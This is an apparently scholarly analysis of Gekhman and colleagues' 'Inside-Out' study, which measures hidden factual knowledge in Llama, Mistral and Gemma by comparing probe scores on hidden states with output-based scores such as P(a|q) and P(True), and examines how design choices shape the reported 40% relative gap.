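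Judge errors need to be checked separately for each relation, because an average over all four hides the differences between them. The human check found no errors for record labels, but about one in eleven accepted answers for manufacturers was wrong, perhaps because it is unclear when a parent company or sister brand counts as the same firm. Anyone relying on the manufacturer results, and on K* in particular, should read the accepted answers or at least check whether the conclusion holds when manufacturers are excluded.

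Verbose answers cause a different problem. Occasionally a model doesn't follow the instruction to reply with a name alone and writes something like "Helen. This answer relates to the Greek mythology context." Each variation counts as a separate answer, so a few questions have a very large number of distinct correct answers. Suppose a score ranks "Helen" above all ten incorrect candidates but ranks 40 longer versions below them. Its K would be 1/41, or about 0.02, even though a correct answer ranks first. P(a|q) is especially prone to this problem because it falls with every extra token. Gekhman and colleagues considered removing such answers with a length limit, but found that it made no difference to their conclusions and report their results without one.

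## Scoring the candidates from outputs and from hidden states

Each labelled candidate needs four scores, three from the model's output probabilities and one from a probe. Gekhman and colleagues compute all four by giving the model a finished text that already contains the candidate, so they can score even an answer that the model would never have written.

### The probability of writing an answer

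For P(a|q), the researchers take the prompt they used for sampling and append the candidate as if the model had just written it, including the formatting markers that surround a chat model's reply. One pass through the model gives the probability of each of the answer's *n* tokens, and the score is their product:

P(a|q) = P(a₁|q) × P(a₂|q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ|q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

P(a|q) is a product of token probabilities, none of which can exceed 1, so each extra token lowers the score or leaves it unchanged. Suppose one name has six tokens with a probability of 0.8 each, and another has two tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The long name scores 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 and the short one scores 0.6² = 0.36. The short name ranks first, even though the model assigned a higher probability to every token in the long one. This ranking is fine for predicting what the model will write, since P(a|q) is the probability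 that it writes exactly that name. As a measure of knowledge, however, P(a|q) mixes up whether a name is right with how many tokens it has.

The product of token probabilities can include or omit the marker that ends the reply. Without the marker, the score for "Volvo" includes every reply that begins with "Volvo", such as "Volvo Buses", so a name can never score below a longer name that begins with it. With the marker, the score covers only replies that stop after "Volvo". The formula in *Inside-Out* runs over the answer's tokens and shows no end marker.

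P(a|q) also splits probability among different names for the same thing. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question asking for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada" because hardly anyone writes that name. The model's grasp of the fact is the same in both cases, but when K is computed, P(a|q) would rank the first pair correctly and the second incorrectly.

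This splitting cannot change the order of two answers if the gap between them is larger than the total probability of everything off the list. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss for each answer as the probability of all its names minus the probability of the one name on the list. The total loss cannot exceed the probability of everything off the list. If "Paris" has 0.60 and "London" 0.25, only 0.15 remains, and "Paris" would stay ahead even if all of it belonged to other names for London. But if two obscure company names have probabilities of 0.03 and 0.02, the other 0.95 could easily reverse their order. The questions in *Inside-Out* are hard for these models, so such low probabilities are probably common there.

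### Correcting for length

The length-normalised score replaces the product with the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

P_norm(a|q) = P(a|q)^(1/n) = exp[(1/n) × (log P(a₁|q) + … + log P(aₙ|q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁))]

In the example of the two names, the long one now scores 0.8 and the short one 0.6, so their order reverses. However, the correction favours long names that are easy to finish. Suppose the first token of a six-token name has a probability of 0.01, and each of the other five has a probability of 0.99 given the tokens before it. The model would write this name less than 1% of the time, yet its normalised score is 0.46, which ranks it above a one-token name with a probability of 0.30.

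Whether normalising helps depends on the task. Holtzman and colleagues found that it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Normalising also doesn't correct for probability split among several names.

Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing P(a|q) by the probability of the same answer after a generic lead-in, such as "the answer is:". This raises the scores of rare phrasings and lowers those of names that are common everywhere. On CommonsenseQA it reached 66.7%, against 61.0% for the raw probability and 57.4% for the normalised one, though on ARC-Easy it did worse than both. The ratio uses only output probabilities, so it would count as an external score, but Gekhman and colleagues did not include it. On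 questions about manufacturers it might lower the score of "BMW", which is a likely reply to almost any question about vehicles, but the size of the effect would have to be measured.

### Asking for a verdict

To compute P(True), Gekhman and colleagues show the model the question and one proposed answer, and ask it to reply "A" if the answer is correct or "B" if it is not. They take the logits of the two letters, *z_A* and *z_B*, and apply the softmax function to these two alone:

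P(True) = exp(z_A) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(z_A) gives

P(True) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_A − z_B))) = σ(z_A − z_B)

The quantity in brackets, z_A − z_B, is the logit margin. Since σ always rises with its input, the candidate with the larger margin also has the larger P(True). For example, margins of 1, 2 and 3 become 0.73, 0.88 and 0.95. The two scores therefore rank every set of candidates identically and have the same K. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, prove the same for any number of options, provided that each has a single-token label. A study that reports logit margins and another that reports P(True) therefore use the same external score if their prompts match.

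The formula also shows that a fixed preference for the letter "A" does not change the order of the candidates, because it adds the same amount to every candidate's margin. A preference that varies with the candidate could affect the order, and one way to reduce this effect is to swap the letters and average the margins.

The equivalence fails if the softmax runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose "A" and "B" have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 for one candidate, and 0.5 and 0.1 for another, with the rest going to other tokens. The first candidate ranks higher by the raw probability of "A", but the second ranks higher if the softmax covers only the two letters, with a score of 0.83 against 0.67. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) starts from the full vocabulary but divides the probability of "A" by the sum for "A" and "B", which gives the same score as a softmax over the two letters.

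Rounding can also break the equivalence. Many models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can store values between 0.5 and 1 only in steps of 1/256. Margins of 3.875 and 4 give probabilities of 0.9797 and 0.9820, which both round to 251/256, or 0.980. The tie at 0.980 between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" may have arisen this way, in which case their margins would have differed. K counts ties as losses, so saving the margin is safer than saving the probability.

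P(True) doesn't multiply probabilities along the answer, so it has no built-in penalty for length, and different wordings of the same answer, such as "Queen Margherita" and "Margherita of Savoy", don't split probability between them. Kadavath and colleagues found that without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% for the model's own answers. Adding examples mainly improved calibration, with less effect on how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones. K ignores calibration, so the lack of examples in Gekhman and colleagues' prompt may have little effect on it. It seems more relevant that their prompt shows each candidate on its own, because Kadavath and colleagues found that the model's judgements improved significantly on every short-answer task when it saw five of its own sampled answers before judging one of them.

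The stated confidence ratings that did poorly in their early trials included probabilities and scores from 0 to 1, 1 to 10 and 1 to 100. The researchers note that such ratings have mainly worked on reasoning tasks. Yet even on the reasoning datasets of Taubenfeld and colleagues, a rating from 0 to 100 ranked the correct response higher in only 56.1% of within-question pairs, compared with 59.0% for length-normalised probability and a still higher share for P(True). Ties may be part of the reason, since a ten-point scale must give many of 30 candidates the same score, whereas a logit margin can differ slightly for each.

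### Scoring with a probe

The internal score starts from the same text as P(a|q), in which the candidate follows the question as the model's own reply. Gekhman and colleagues save the model's hidden state for this text, written *h(q, a)*, and pass it to a linear probe:

score(q, a) = σ(w·h(q, a) + b)

They fit *w* and *b* by logistic regression, which searches for the values that make the training labels most probable.

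For ranking, most of this formula drops out. The probe places a correct answer *a* above an incorrect answer *a′* to the same question exactly when

w·[h(q, a) − h(q, a′)] > 0

Only the difference between the two hidden states counts, so whatever they have in common cancels.

The training set has 2,000 questions, 500 for each of the four relations. Each question supplies one correct and one incorrect answer, for a total of 4,000 labelled examples. A hidden state in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 numbers, so its probe has 4,097 adjustable values, enough to fit 4,000 examples almost regardless of how they are labelled. A perfect score on the training set would therefore not be evidence that the hidden states distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so the probe has to be tested on other questions. The result may depend on how strongly the fitting procedure discourages large weights.

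Gekhman and colleagues train one probe for each layer and keep the layer that does best on the development set, which has between 189 and 198 questions depending on the model. The test questions play no part in this choice, so it doesn't inflate the test result. The best layer varies with the data, so a layer fixed in advance from one dataset could easily be a bad choice for another. Servedio and colleagues repeated Azaria and Mitchell's study and trained 20 networks on each of five layers. For true and false statements built from tables, layer 16 of Llama 2 7B gave an average accuracy of 82.8% and the last layer 73.3%. For sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself, that model's last layer did better than its middle one, with an AUC of 0.77 compared with 0.68.

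Several other choices made little difference in early trials. Training a separate probe for each relation led to similar conclusions, so Gekhman and colleagues use one probe for all four. Performance was also similar when they took the hidden state from the P(True) prompt, where the model judges the answer instead of writing it, and when they halved the training set to 1,000 questions. They infer from the last result that the probe has enough data. More questions of the same kind would probably add little, but the result does not show how a probe would perform with a different kind of training pair.

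### Choosing the training pairs

Gekhman and colleagues call their method knowledge-aware probing. Their idea is to train mostly on questions the model can answer, because only then should its hidden states contain what is needed to tell right answers from wrong ones. They classify training examples by two properties, whether the model knows the answer to the question and whether the candidate is correct:

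| | Model knows the answer | Model does not know the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is correct** | used as a positive example | left out |
| **Candidate is wrong** | used as a negative example | left out |

Nobody can observe directly whether a model knows an answer, so they use its greedy reply as a stand-in. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take questions from the training part of EntityQuestions and record the model's greedy answer to each.
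2. Keep the question only if that answer exactly matches the gold answer. The greedy answer becomes the positive example.
3. Sample 200 more answers at a temperature of 2, and have the judge model label them.
4. Discard the question if none of the 200 is wrong. Otherwise pick one wrong answer at random as the negative example.
5. Draw 500 of the surviving questions for each relation.

Exact matching rejects many correct answers, as the check of the judge showed, but here that only makes the pool smaller. The answers it accepts are very likely to be correct, and the researchers don't have to run the judge on every greedy answer.

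The high temperature is needed because a model rarely errs on a question it can answer. Suppose it gives the right one-token name a probability of 0.999 and a single wrong name 0.001. At a temperature of 1, there is an 82% chance that 200 samples contain no wrong answer. A temperature of 2 raises the wrong name's probability to about 0.03 and cuts that chance to 0.2%. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate wrong answers that a model gives out of ignorance from those it gives despite having the knowledge, and find that the second kind is common across models and datasets. Models also err on different questions, which is a reason to build a separate training set for each model, as Gekhman and colleagues do.

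### Two ways a probe can learn the wrong thing

Researchers often train a probe by pairing each question's gold answer with an invented wrong one. However, a model usually assigns invented answers very low probability. If the wrong answer for Umberto's wife is a name drawn at random from a list, the probe can separate the pair by likelihood alone, without any information about whom Umberto married. At worst, such a probe would rank candidates much as P(a|q) does, putting "BMW" above "Volvo Buses", and would miss hidden knowledge even where the hidden states contained it.

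*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) shows that likelihood can be a poor proxy for truth. Probes trained to recognise likely text were accurate at identifying true statements in a set of Spanish–English translations, where likelihood and truth had a correlation of 0.95. The same probes did worse than chance on datasets where true statements tended to be less likely than false ones.

Gekhman and colleagues try to avoid this by sampling wrong answers from the model itself, so that they are at least plausible under the model. This narrows the difference in likelihood but doesn't remove it, because the greedy answer will usually still be more probable than a wrong answer sampled at high temperature. Yu and colleagues found that a probe's choices differ greatly depending on whether the correct answer in its training pairs was the more or the less probable one.

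The closest outside test suggests that plausible negatives may matter less than one would expect. Servedio and colleagues trained networks on Azaria and Mitchell's statements, where the false versions use random substitutions, and on a new version where the model assigns each false statement about the same probability as the true one. For the new version, they kept only facts whose true statement ranked in the model's most likely tenth. On the new statements, networks using layer 16 of Llama 2 7B were 74.5% accurate after training on the random substitutions and 76.9% accurate after training on the plausible ones. At layers 20 and 24, training on the random substitutions gave better results. However, these networks classified single statements, and the effect on ranking many answers to one question could be larger.

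The other common method is to let the model answer each question and label its answers right or wrong. Most of the correct answers will then be about topics the model knows, and most of the wrong ones about topics it doesn't. A probe trained on these answers may learn only whether the model knows the topic, just as the probe in the earlier example learned only to distinguish famous people from obscure ones.

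Xi and colleagues' probe was much better at telling questions apart than at telling answers apart. Within a question, it ranked sampled answers about as well as counting how often each answer came up, so picking the answer with the highest probe score was hardly better than a majority vote.

When every training question is paired with one right and one wrong answer, familiarity with the question doesn't help a probe tell the answers apart, because it is the same for both. This holds even if the training set includes questions the model can't answer. *LUMOS* (2026), which follows facts from a model's training data to its behaviour, pairs answers this way without requiring the model's greedy reply to be correct. Restricting the training set to known questions serves a separate purpose, which is to exclude examples that add only noise. If the model has never learned who made a certain bus, for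 example, nothing in its hidden states corresponds to the label "correct".

Under this restriction, the probe learns from questions that the model answers correctly, but for most of the test questions, the model produced no correct answer in 1,000 samples. If the pattern that marks a correct answer is weaker or different on those questions, the probe will understate what the hidden states contain.

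Servedio and colleagues tried a different rule for choosing training pairs from trivia questions. They sampled ten answers per question, kept the questions that the model got right about half the time, and used both the right and the wrong answers, so the two kinds were roughly balanced. For Llama 2 7B, their networks' best average accuracy was only 59%. This result cannot be compared directly with *Inside-Out*, because the models were older, the training sets were small and the networks were tested on questions from other quiz sites, but it does show that the choice of training pairs matters.

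Gekhman and colleagues argue for their rule but did not test it against the alternatives. They present the two faults as possible risks and say they did not check whether either would arise in their setting. One successful probe is enough to show that hidden knowledge exists, but without this comparison we don't know how much of the measured gap comes from their way of choosing pairs.

### Keeping facts out of the probe

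A trained probe could in principle add facts that the model itself doesn't know. As a basic safeguard, the filters described earlier are meant to keep any fact from appearing in both the training and the test questions. Researchers long assumed that this was enough, since learning where Dante was born reveals nothing about where John Donne was born.

Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) showed in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* that the assumption is wrong. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on facts from Wikidata and tested it on other facts of the same kinds, with no language model involved. It got 24.6% right on average, and 62.0% for manufacturers, compared with 8.9% for always naming the most common company. The classifier had learned, for example, that a subject with "Chevrolet" in its name is made by Chevrolet.

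*Inside-Out* filters out questions that contain their own gold answer, which removes the Chevrolet Impala question but not partial overlaps such as "Volvo B58" and "Volvo Buses". The text-only classifiers did no better than chance on the test questions, which rules out another shortcut. If one record label were the right answer unusually often, a classifier that saw only words could have learned to favour it and would have scored above chance. This result is weaker evidence against a shortcut based on overlapping names. If the classifiers were linear and counted words without distinguishing question from answer, they could not have learned that an answer sharing a word with the question is more likely to be right.

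A control that Zhong and colleagues used would cover both cases. They ran their method on a network with the same design as the language model but with random parameters. This network has no knowledge, so anything the method got right must have come from the training facts. The method did get some answers right, by exploiting common answers and by picking up patterns in the words. A probe could be tested the same way, by training it on the hidden states of an untrained copy of the model and computing K on the test questions. A K clearly above that of random scores would show how much the probe can achieve without the model's knowledge.

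### What a report has to specify

Small omissions make these measurements hard to repeat. Azaria and Mitchell did not say which token's hidden state they used, and Servedio and colleagues had to read the code to learn that it was the last. *LUMOS* gives more detail. It uses the hidden state of the last token in the text, rescales each number in that state to a common range of variation, and chooses the layer by AUC on a development set. But it reports the average probe score for correct answers, which depends on calibration and can't be compared with K.

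To reproduce a measured gap, another group would need to know:

- the exact prompts, including any worked examples, and whether P(a|q) counts the end-of-reply marker;
- whether P(True) uses two letters or the full vocabulary, at what numerical precision, and how K treats ties;
- the text, token position and layer from which the hidden state comes;
- how the researchers fitted the probe, including any rescaling and any penalty on large weights, and by what measure they chose the layer;
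- where the positive and negative training examples come from, with the temperature, the number of samples and the rule for picking one;
- which overlaps between training and test questions they removed, and how a text-only classifier or an untrained model scores on the same test.

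## The measured gap in Llama, Mistral and Gemma

The study compared the probe with the external scores for each of three models on each of four relations, making 12 comparisons. In all 12, the probe had a higher average K than P(a|q), length-normalised P(a|q) and P(True), and it also had the highest K*. The models are "instruct" versions, which their developers trained further to follow instructions after the initial training on text. Gekhman and colleagues chose these versions because they are the ones people use.

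To check that the differences were not noise, the researchers shuffled the test questions for each model and relation and split them into 50 groups of about eight. They computed K for the probe and for the best external score in each group, then ran a paired t-test on the 50 pairs. All 12 differences in K were significant at the 5% level, as were the differences in K*. If the probe had no real advantage, 12 such tests would produce 0.6 significant results on average. The test accounts for chance differences between questions, but not for variation from training a new probe or drawing another 1,000 answers.

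The gap varies widely between models. On average over the four relations, the probe's K exceeded the best external K by 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. The average, 40%, is the study's best-known figure, although none of the models has a gap close to it. In a smaller experiment with Qwen3-32B, the gap was 12.5%. That model is several times larger than the others, but it also comes from a different developer, so the result doesn't show that gaps shrink with size.

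The percentages depend on the study's design, but they still limit how good the external scores could have been. K cannot exceed 1, so a gap of 57% requires an external K of at most 1/1.57, or 0.64. Gemma's best external score therefore had a K no higher than 0.64 in at least one of the four relations, compared with an average of 0.5 for random scores. The same calculation gives a limit of 0.88 for Llama.

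### Why Llama's gap is small

P(True) was the best external score in all 12 comparisons, so every reported gap is between the probe and P(True). Llama's gap is small because its P(True) does nearly as well as its probe. Its other two external scores are much further behind, so the reported gap for Llama would have been much larger without P(True).

The size of the gap can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose a hypothetical model has a K of 0.60 for P(a|q), 0.80 for P(True) and 0.91 for the probe. The probe's K is then 52% higher than that of P(a|q) but only 14% higher than that of P(True). Of the 0.31 difference between the probe and P(a|q), 0.20 is the advantage of recognising an answer over generating it, and only the remaining 0.11 counts as hidden knowledge.

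The three models differ in how well their own judgements reflect what a probe can detect. Llama generates poor rankings but recognises correct answers well. Gemma and Mistral also recognise correct answers better than they generate them, but their judgements miss more of what the probe detects.

*The Future of Facts* (2026) reports controlled training experiments in which models consistently learned to verify a fact before they could generate it. Further training also damaged verification less than generation. A model that has only partly learned an obscure fact may therefore be able to confirm the answer but not produce it. This may be common in *Inside-Out*, because EntityQuestions has many obscure subjects.

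The same experiments also suggest one way P(True) can fail, because a model sometimes verified both the old and new answers as correct after researchers updated a fact. Something similar could happen with a musician who has changed record labels. If the model gives both labels a P(True) close to 1, their order is largely arbitrary, and P(True) may rank the wrong label higher even though the model has information about both.

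### Correct answers that never came up

The most extreme cases of hidden knowledge are correct answers that the model never produced. In 9% of questions, the gold answer did not appear in 1,000 samples, but when the researchers added it by hand, the probe ranked it above every incorrect candidate. They also applied a stricter test requiring that the model had sampled no correct answer under any name, that P(a|q) for the gold answer was below 0.01, and that K* was 1. On average, 7.2% of questions passed. The Volvo question would fail this test because the model sampled "Volvo".

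Luck is unlikely to explain many of these cases. The counts from the check of the judge model imply that spouse questions had more than 200 distinct candidates on average. With 200 candidates, random scoring would rank the gold answer first 0.5% of the time. A probe could still favour the gold answer for reasons other than knowledge, such as the answer's naming style.

Adding the gold answer raised the probe's K* in all 12 comparisons. It never raised K* for P(a|q), and lowered it in seven. The result for P(a|q) is almost inevitable, because an answer that never appeared in 1,000 samples is very unlikely to be the most probable one. If the model has already ranked another name for the correct answer first, adding a gold answer with a low score makes a perfect ranking imperfect.

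Gekhman and colleagues make this comparison only for P(a|q) and the probe, so P(True) might also rank some of the never-sampled answers first. These cases are good evidence that sampling can miss answers the model has information about, but they don't show how many the model would fail to recognise if asked.

### Choosing one answer from a thousand

To test whether the probe could improve the answers users receive, the researchers kept the highest-scoring of the 1,000 sampled answers to each question. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a correct answer.

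| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| Most frequent answer | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Highest P(a\|q) | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Highest probe score | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Highest probe score, gold answer added | 34.5 | 33.9 | 27.6 | 32.0 |
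| Perfect selector | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

On average, greedy decoding was right for 21.2% of questions and the probe for 23.7%, a relative improvement of about 12%. When the researchers added the gold answer to the candidates wherever the model had not sampled it, the probe reached 32.0%. A perfect selector, which picks a correct answer whenever the model has sampled one, would reach 44.3%.

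Nearly half of the probe's gain over greedy decoding can be achieved without hidden states. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest P(a|q) gives 22.3%, which improves on greedy decoding because greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete answer. The probe adds another 1.4 percentage points. The table has no row for P(True), the best external score by K, so we can't tell whether P(True) would have achieved the same gain as the probe.

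Adding the gold answer to the candidates requires already knowing it, so nobody could use this version in practice. It shows how much accuracy the model loses by failing to sample correct answers. For 8.3% of questions, the probe would have chosen correctly if the gold answer had been among the candidates.

A larger loss occurs when the model samples a correct answer but the probe ranks an incorrect one above it. This happens for 20.6% of questions, the difference between the perfect selector's score and the probe's. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that in many of these cases the model may have guessed the correct answer without knowing it. If so, the perfect selector's 44.3% overstates what the models know. A better probe might still recover some of these answers.

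### Why Gemma gains so little

Gemma has the largest gap in K but gains least from selecting answers with the probe. Its accuracy rises from 22.7% to 23.7%, about 17 more correct answers on its 1,735 test questions. Llama has the smallest gap, yet its accuracy rises from 22.1% to 25.4%. Adding the gold answer raises the probe's accuracy by a further 9.1 percentage points for Llama but only 3.9 for Gemma. Mistral has both a large gap and large gains, so the gains neither rise nor fall consistently with the size of the gap.

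This is possible because a higher K need not mean a better top answer. For example, a question might have one correct answer and 200 incorrect ones. If P(True) ranks the correct answer 81st, above 120 of the incorrect ones, its K is 0.60. If the probe ranks it 13th, its K is 0.94. The relative gap is 57%, but both methods select a wrong answer.

Now suppose that, for another model, P(True) ranks the correct answer 26th (K = 0.875) and the probe ranks it first (K = 1). The gap is only 14%, but using the probe to pick the top answer replaces a wrong answer with the correct one. The two sets of results are compatible if Gemma's probe mostly moves correct answers from the middle of the ranking to near the top, while Llama's more often moves them into first place. The published averages are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

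The variety of Gemma's answers may also contribute. A randomly chosen answer is right half as often as the greedy one for Gemma, compared with about three-quarters as often for Llama, which suggests that Gemma's samples contain more wrong answers for each correct one. If a single wrong answer outscores every correct one on the probe, the wrong answer is selected, but on a question with one correct answer and 200 incorrect ones, this lowers K by only 0.005.

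The two results also use different baselines. The gap in K measures the probe's advantage over P(True), while the gain in accuracy measures its advantage over greedy decoding. A model with poor P(True) scores can therefore have a large gap even if its probe is no better than another model's at finding the correct answer.

Gemma sampled a correct answer for 49.8% of questions, more than Llama or Mistral, so its small gain is not due to a lack of correct answers for the probe to select. When the samples included a correct answer, the probe chose one 48% of the time for Gemma and 57% of the time for both Llama and Mistral.

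### Explanations that nobody has tested

Gekhman and colleagues think the differences between models probably come from their training data, training methods or architecture, but they test none of these. The three models come from three developers and differ in many ways at once, so comparing them cannot show which factor is responsible.

*Inside-Out* also suggests two reasons why hidden knowledge might exist, both involving post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training may concentrate probability on one answer, leaving very little for others that were previously plausible. It may also emphasize style so much that the model favors a fluent answer over an accurate one. The paper tests neither idea, and its main comparison includes no base models, which have not been post-trained.

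Concentrated probability would explain the never-sampled answers more easily than the gap in K. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the last is correct. If post-training in effect raises each probability to the fifth power and rescales the results, the correct answer's probability falls to about 0.0001. In 1,000 samples, that answer would have appeared about 100 times before post-training, but afterward there is an 88% chance that it never appears. The three answers stay in the same order, so K for P(a|q) does not change.

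Post-training would reduce K only if it moved wrong answers above correct ones. Even that would not fully explain the reported gaps, because they are measured between the probe and P(True). An explanation therefore has to account for why the model's judgements are worse than the probe's, and neither suggestion does so directly.

Some evidence suggests that post-training can make models worse at producing facts. In *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, Khalil and Mourad (2026) describe their entry in a competition where a language model must list every correct object for a subject and relation, without retrieval or fine-tuning. An instruct model scored 0.5681 through its chat interface, while its base version scored 0.6836 when prompted to complete text. They attribute the difference to the models' parameters, not to the prompting.

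That result covers only the model's output, so it doesn't show whether the instruct model lost the facts or kept them and stopped producing them. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) tests whether a fine-tuned model can still recognise facts that it gets wrong but its base model answers correctly. A model that still recognises a fact has not lost it entirely, but recognition is also an output, so it cannot show that the remaining knowledge is hidden. The paper's proposed remedy is to train the fine-tuned model to stay close to the base model's token probabilities on general factual text.

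Gekhman and colleagues propose other remedies: training models on several correct phrasings of each answer, using hidden states to guide decoding, or rewarding factual accuracy over style during reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that adjusts a model according to scores for its outputs. Whether any of them would narrow the gap depends on its cause.

A more direct test of the post-training explanation would be to compute K for the probe and every external score in both the base and instruct versions of the same model, using the same questions and candidate answers. If post-training causes the gap, the gap should be smaller in the base version. The P(True) prompt would need careful design, because a base model may not follow an instruction to reply with "A" or "B". Without worked examples, its P(True) scores could be poor for that reason alone, which would make the gap look larger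 than it is.

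## How far the size of the gap depends on the design

The 40% figure depends on several design choices, starting with the use of a ratio. The values of K in this table are invented, and the internal score is 0.12 higher than the external score in every row.

| Best external K | Internal K | Difference | Relative gap | Share of lost pairs recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 40% | 17% |
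| 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.12 | 15% | 60% |

The last column divides the difference by the share of pairs that the external score gets wrong. The first model has the most hidden knowledge when measured by the relative gap, while the third has the most when measured by the last column. Neither measure is wrong, but the same difference gives a larger relative gap when the external score is lower, and the relative gap uses zero as its baseline even though random scores would average 0.5.

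Averaging ratios adds to the effect. Suppose one relation has an external K of 0.40 and an internal K of 0.80, and another has 0.80 and 0.88. The relative gaps are 100% and 10%, which average 55%. Averaging the K values first gives 0.60 and 0.84, a relative gap of 40%.

Gekhman and colleagues reported "an average gap of 40%" in an early abstract and added the word "relative" in later ones. Without that word, readers can easily mistake the figure for 40 percentage points, which is impossible here. Since K cannot exceed 1, a relative gap of *r* allows a difference of at most *r*/(1 + *r*). This limit is 0.36 for Gemma, 0.32 for Mistral and 0.12 for Llama, or 27 percentage points on average, and it is lower wherever the probe's K is below 1. *Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs*, a short summary on a training site, makes a different mistake. It says that models encode "up to 40% more", which presents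 the average as a maximum, although two of the three models exceed it.

### With and without the inserted answer

For more than half of the questions, K depends on a gold answer that the researchers inserted. To measure the effect, Gekhman and colleagues recomputed K and K* for P(a|q) and the probe using only sampled answers, setting both measures to 0 for any question without a correct sample.

A question that scores 0 under both methods shrinks both averages by the same factor, so it has no effect on their ratio. The relative gap without insertion is therefore just the gap on questions where the model found a correct answer at least once. Insertion brings in the other questions, and the gap there may be quite different. Here is an invented case in which 44 questions have a correct sample, with an external K of 0.70 and a probe K of 0.80, and 56 have none, with 0.50 and 0.80 after insertion:

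| Treatment of the 56 questions | External K | Probe K | Difference | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set K to 0 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 14% |
| Leave them out | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Insert the gold answer | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 36% |

With other values, insertion could narrow the gap instead. In the real data, it raised average K for both scores in every comparison, but substantially more for the probe, so the absolute gap between the probe and P(a|q) grew. The published comparison leaves out P(True), the best external score and the one used for the 40% figure. Nobody has reported how large the gap between the probe and P(True) is without insertion, or whether it remains for all three models.

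Insertion raised K* for the probe but never for P(a|q), and part of this difference results from the sampling. The answers that 1,000 samples miss are those with low P(a|q), so P(a|q) in effect helped determine which answers were missing, while the probe's scores had no influence.

The probe's gains still need explaining, but the failure of P(a|q) to gain adds almost nothing to that evidence.

Average K can rise for P(a|q) even though K* does not. Suppose an inserted answer has a probability of 0.0005, and 120 of the 200 wrong candidates have lower probabilities. K rises from 0 to 0.6, while K* stays at 0. In 97% of the questions where K rose for P(a|q), the model had sampled no correct answer, so K started at 0 because of the rule for such questions, not because of a bad ranking.

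A fairer test would also insert wrong names that the model had never sampled, such as the gold answers to other questions about the same relation. Some wrong answers would then be as improbable under P(a|q) as the correct one, and the probe could not succeed just by scoring names from the dataset higher.

Discarding the questions where every sampled answer was correct has a smaller effect. If the remaining questions had an external K of 0.60 and an internal K of 0.84, restoring the discarded 8%, with a K of 1 on both measures, would reduce the gap from 40% to 35%.

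### One wording and one prompt

The definition of K averages over all the ways to ask a question, but the study uses only the dataset's own wording. If that wording is typical, adding others should make average K more precise without changing it much. K* can fall but not rise, because it requires a perfect ranking under every wording. If a score had an independent 80% chance of a perfect ranking under each of five wordings, it would have a perfect ranking under all five only 33% of the time.

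Wording matters for individual questions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) tests each question with 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five decoding settings, and counts knowledge as accessible if any variant produces a correct reply. Between 18% and 24% of questions moved from apparently unknown to accessible, and the share levelled off as the number of variants grew. Some of the correct replies may have been lucky guesses, since each question got so many attempts.

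*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) compares methods for finding gaps in a model's knowledge. Shuffling the answer options could reduce a method's agreement with itself to around 40%. These methods decide whether the model knows an answer, and a small shift in a score near a cut-off can reverse that decision. K has no cut-off, so it is probably steadier.

New wordings would change the gap only if they affected the probe and P(True) differently. That is possible because the probe is trained on questions that use the same templates as the test questions, whereas P(True) involves no training. A probe trained on one template might lose accuracy on another, which would narrow the gap. But P(True) might instead lose more accuracy than the probe. Gekhman and colleagues did not test several wordings because of the computation required. They also mention scoring whole statements, such as "The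 Empire State Building is located in NYC", but prefer questions because they make it easier to vary only the answer.

The instructions around the question are another source of variation. The researchers revised the answering prompt until the models reliably named the right type of entity. Performance varied little after that, but they did not optimise the prompt, and they accept that a carefully written one might do significantly better. Changing the prompt changes which candidates the model samples, the value of P(a|q), and the hidden states the probe receives.

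The prompt for P(True) affects the gap more directly, because every reported gap uses P(True) as its baseline. Gemma has no separate slot for system instructions, so the researchers joined the system and user instructions into one message. They replaced this joined prompt for answering because it did not work well enough, but used it for P(True). If it also weakened Gemma's judgements, part of Gemma's 57% gap comes from the prompt. This can't fully explain large gaps, because Mistral did receive system instructions and has a 48% gap.

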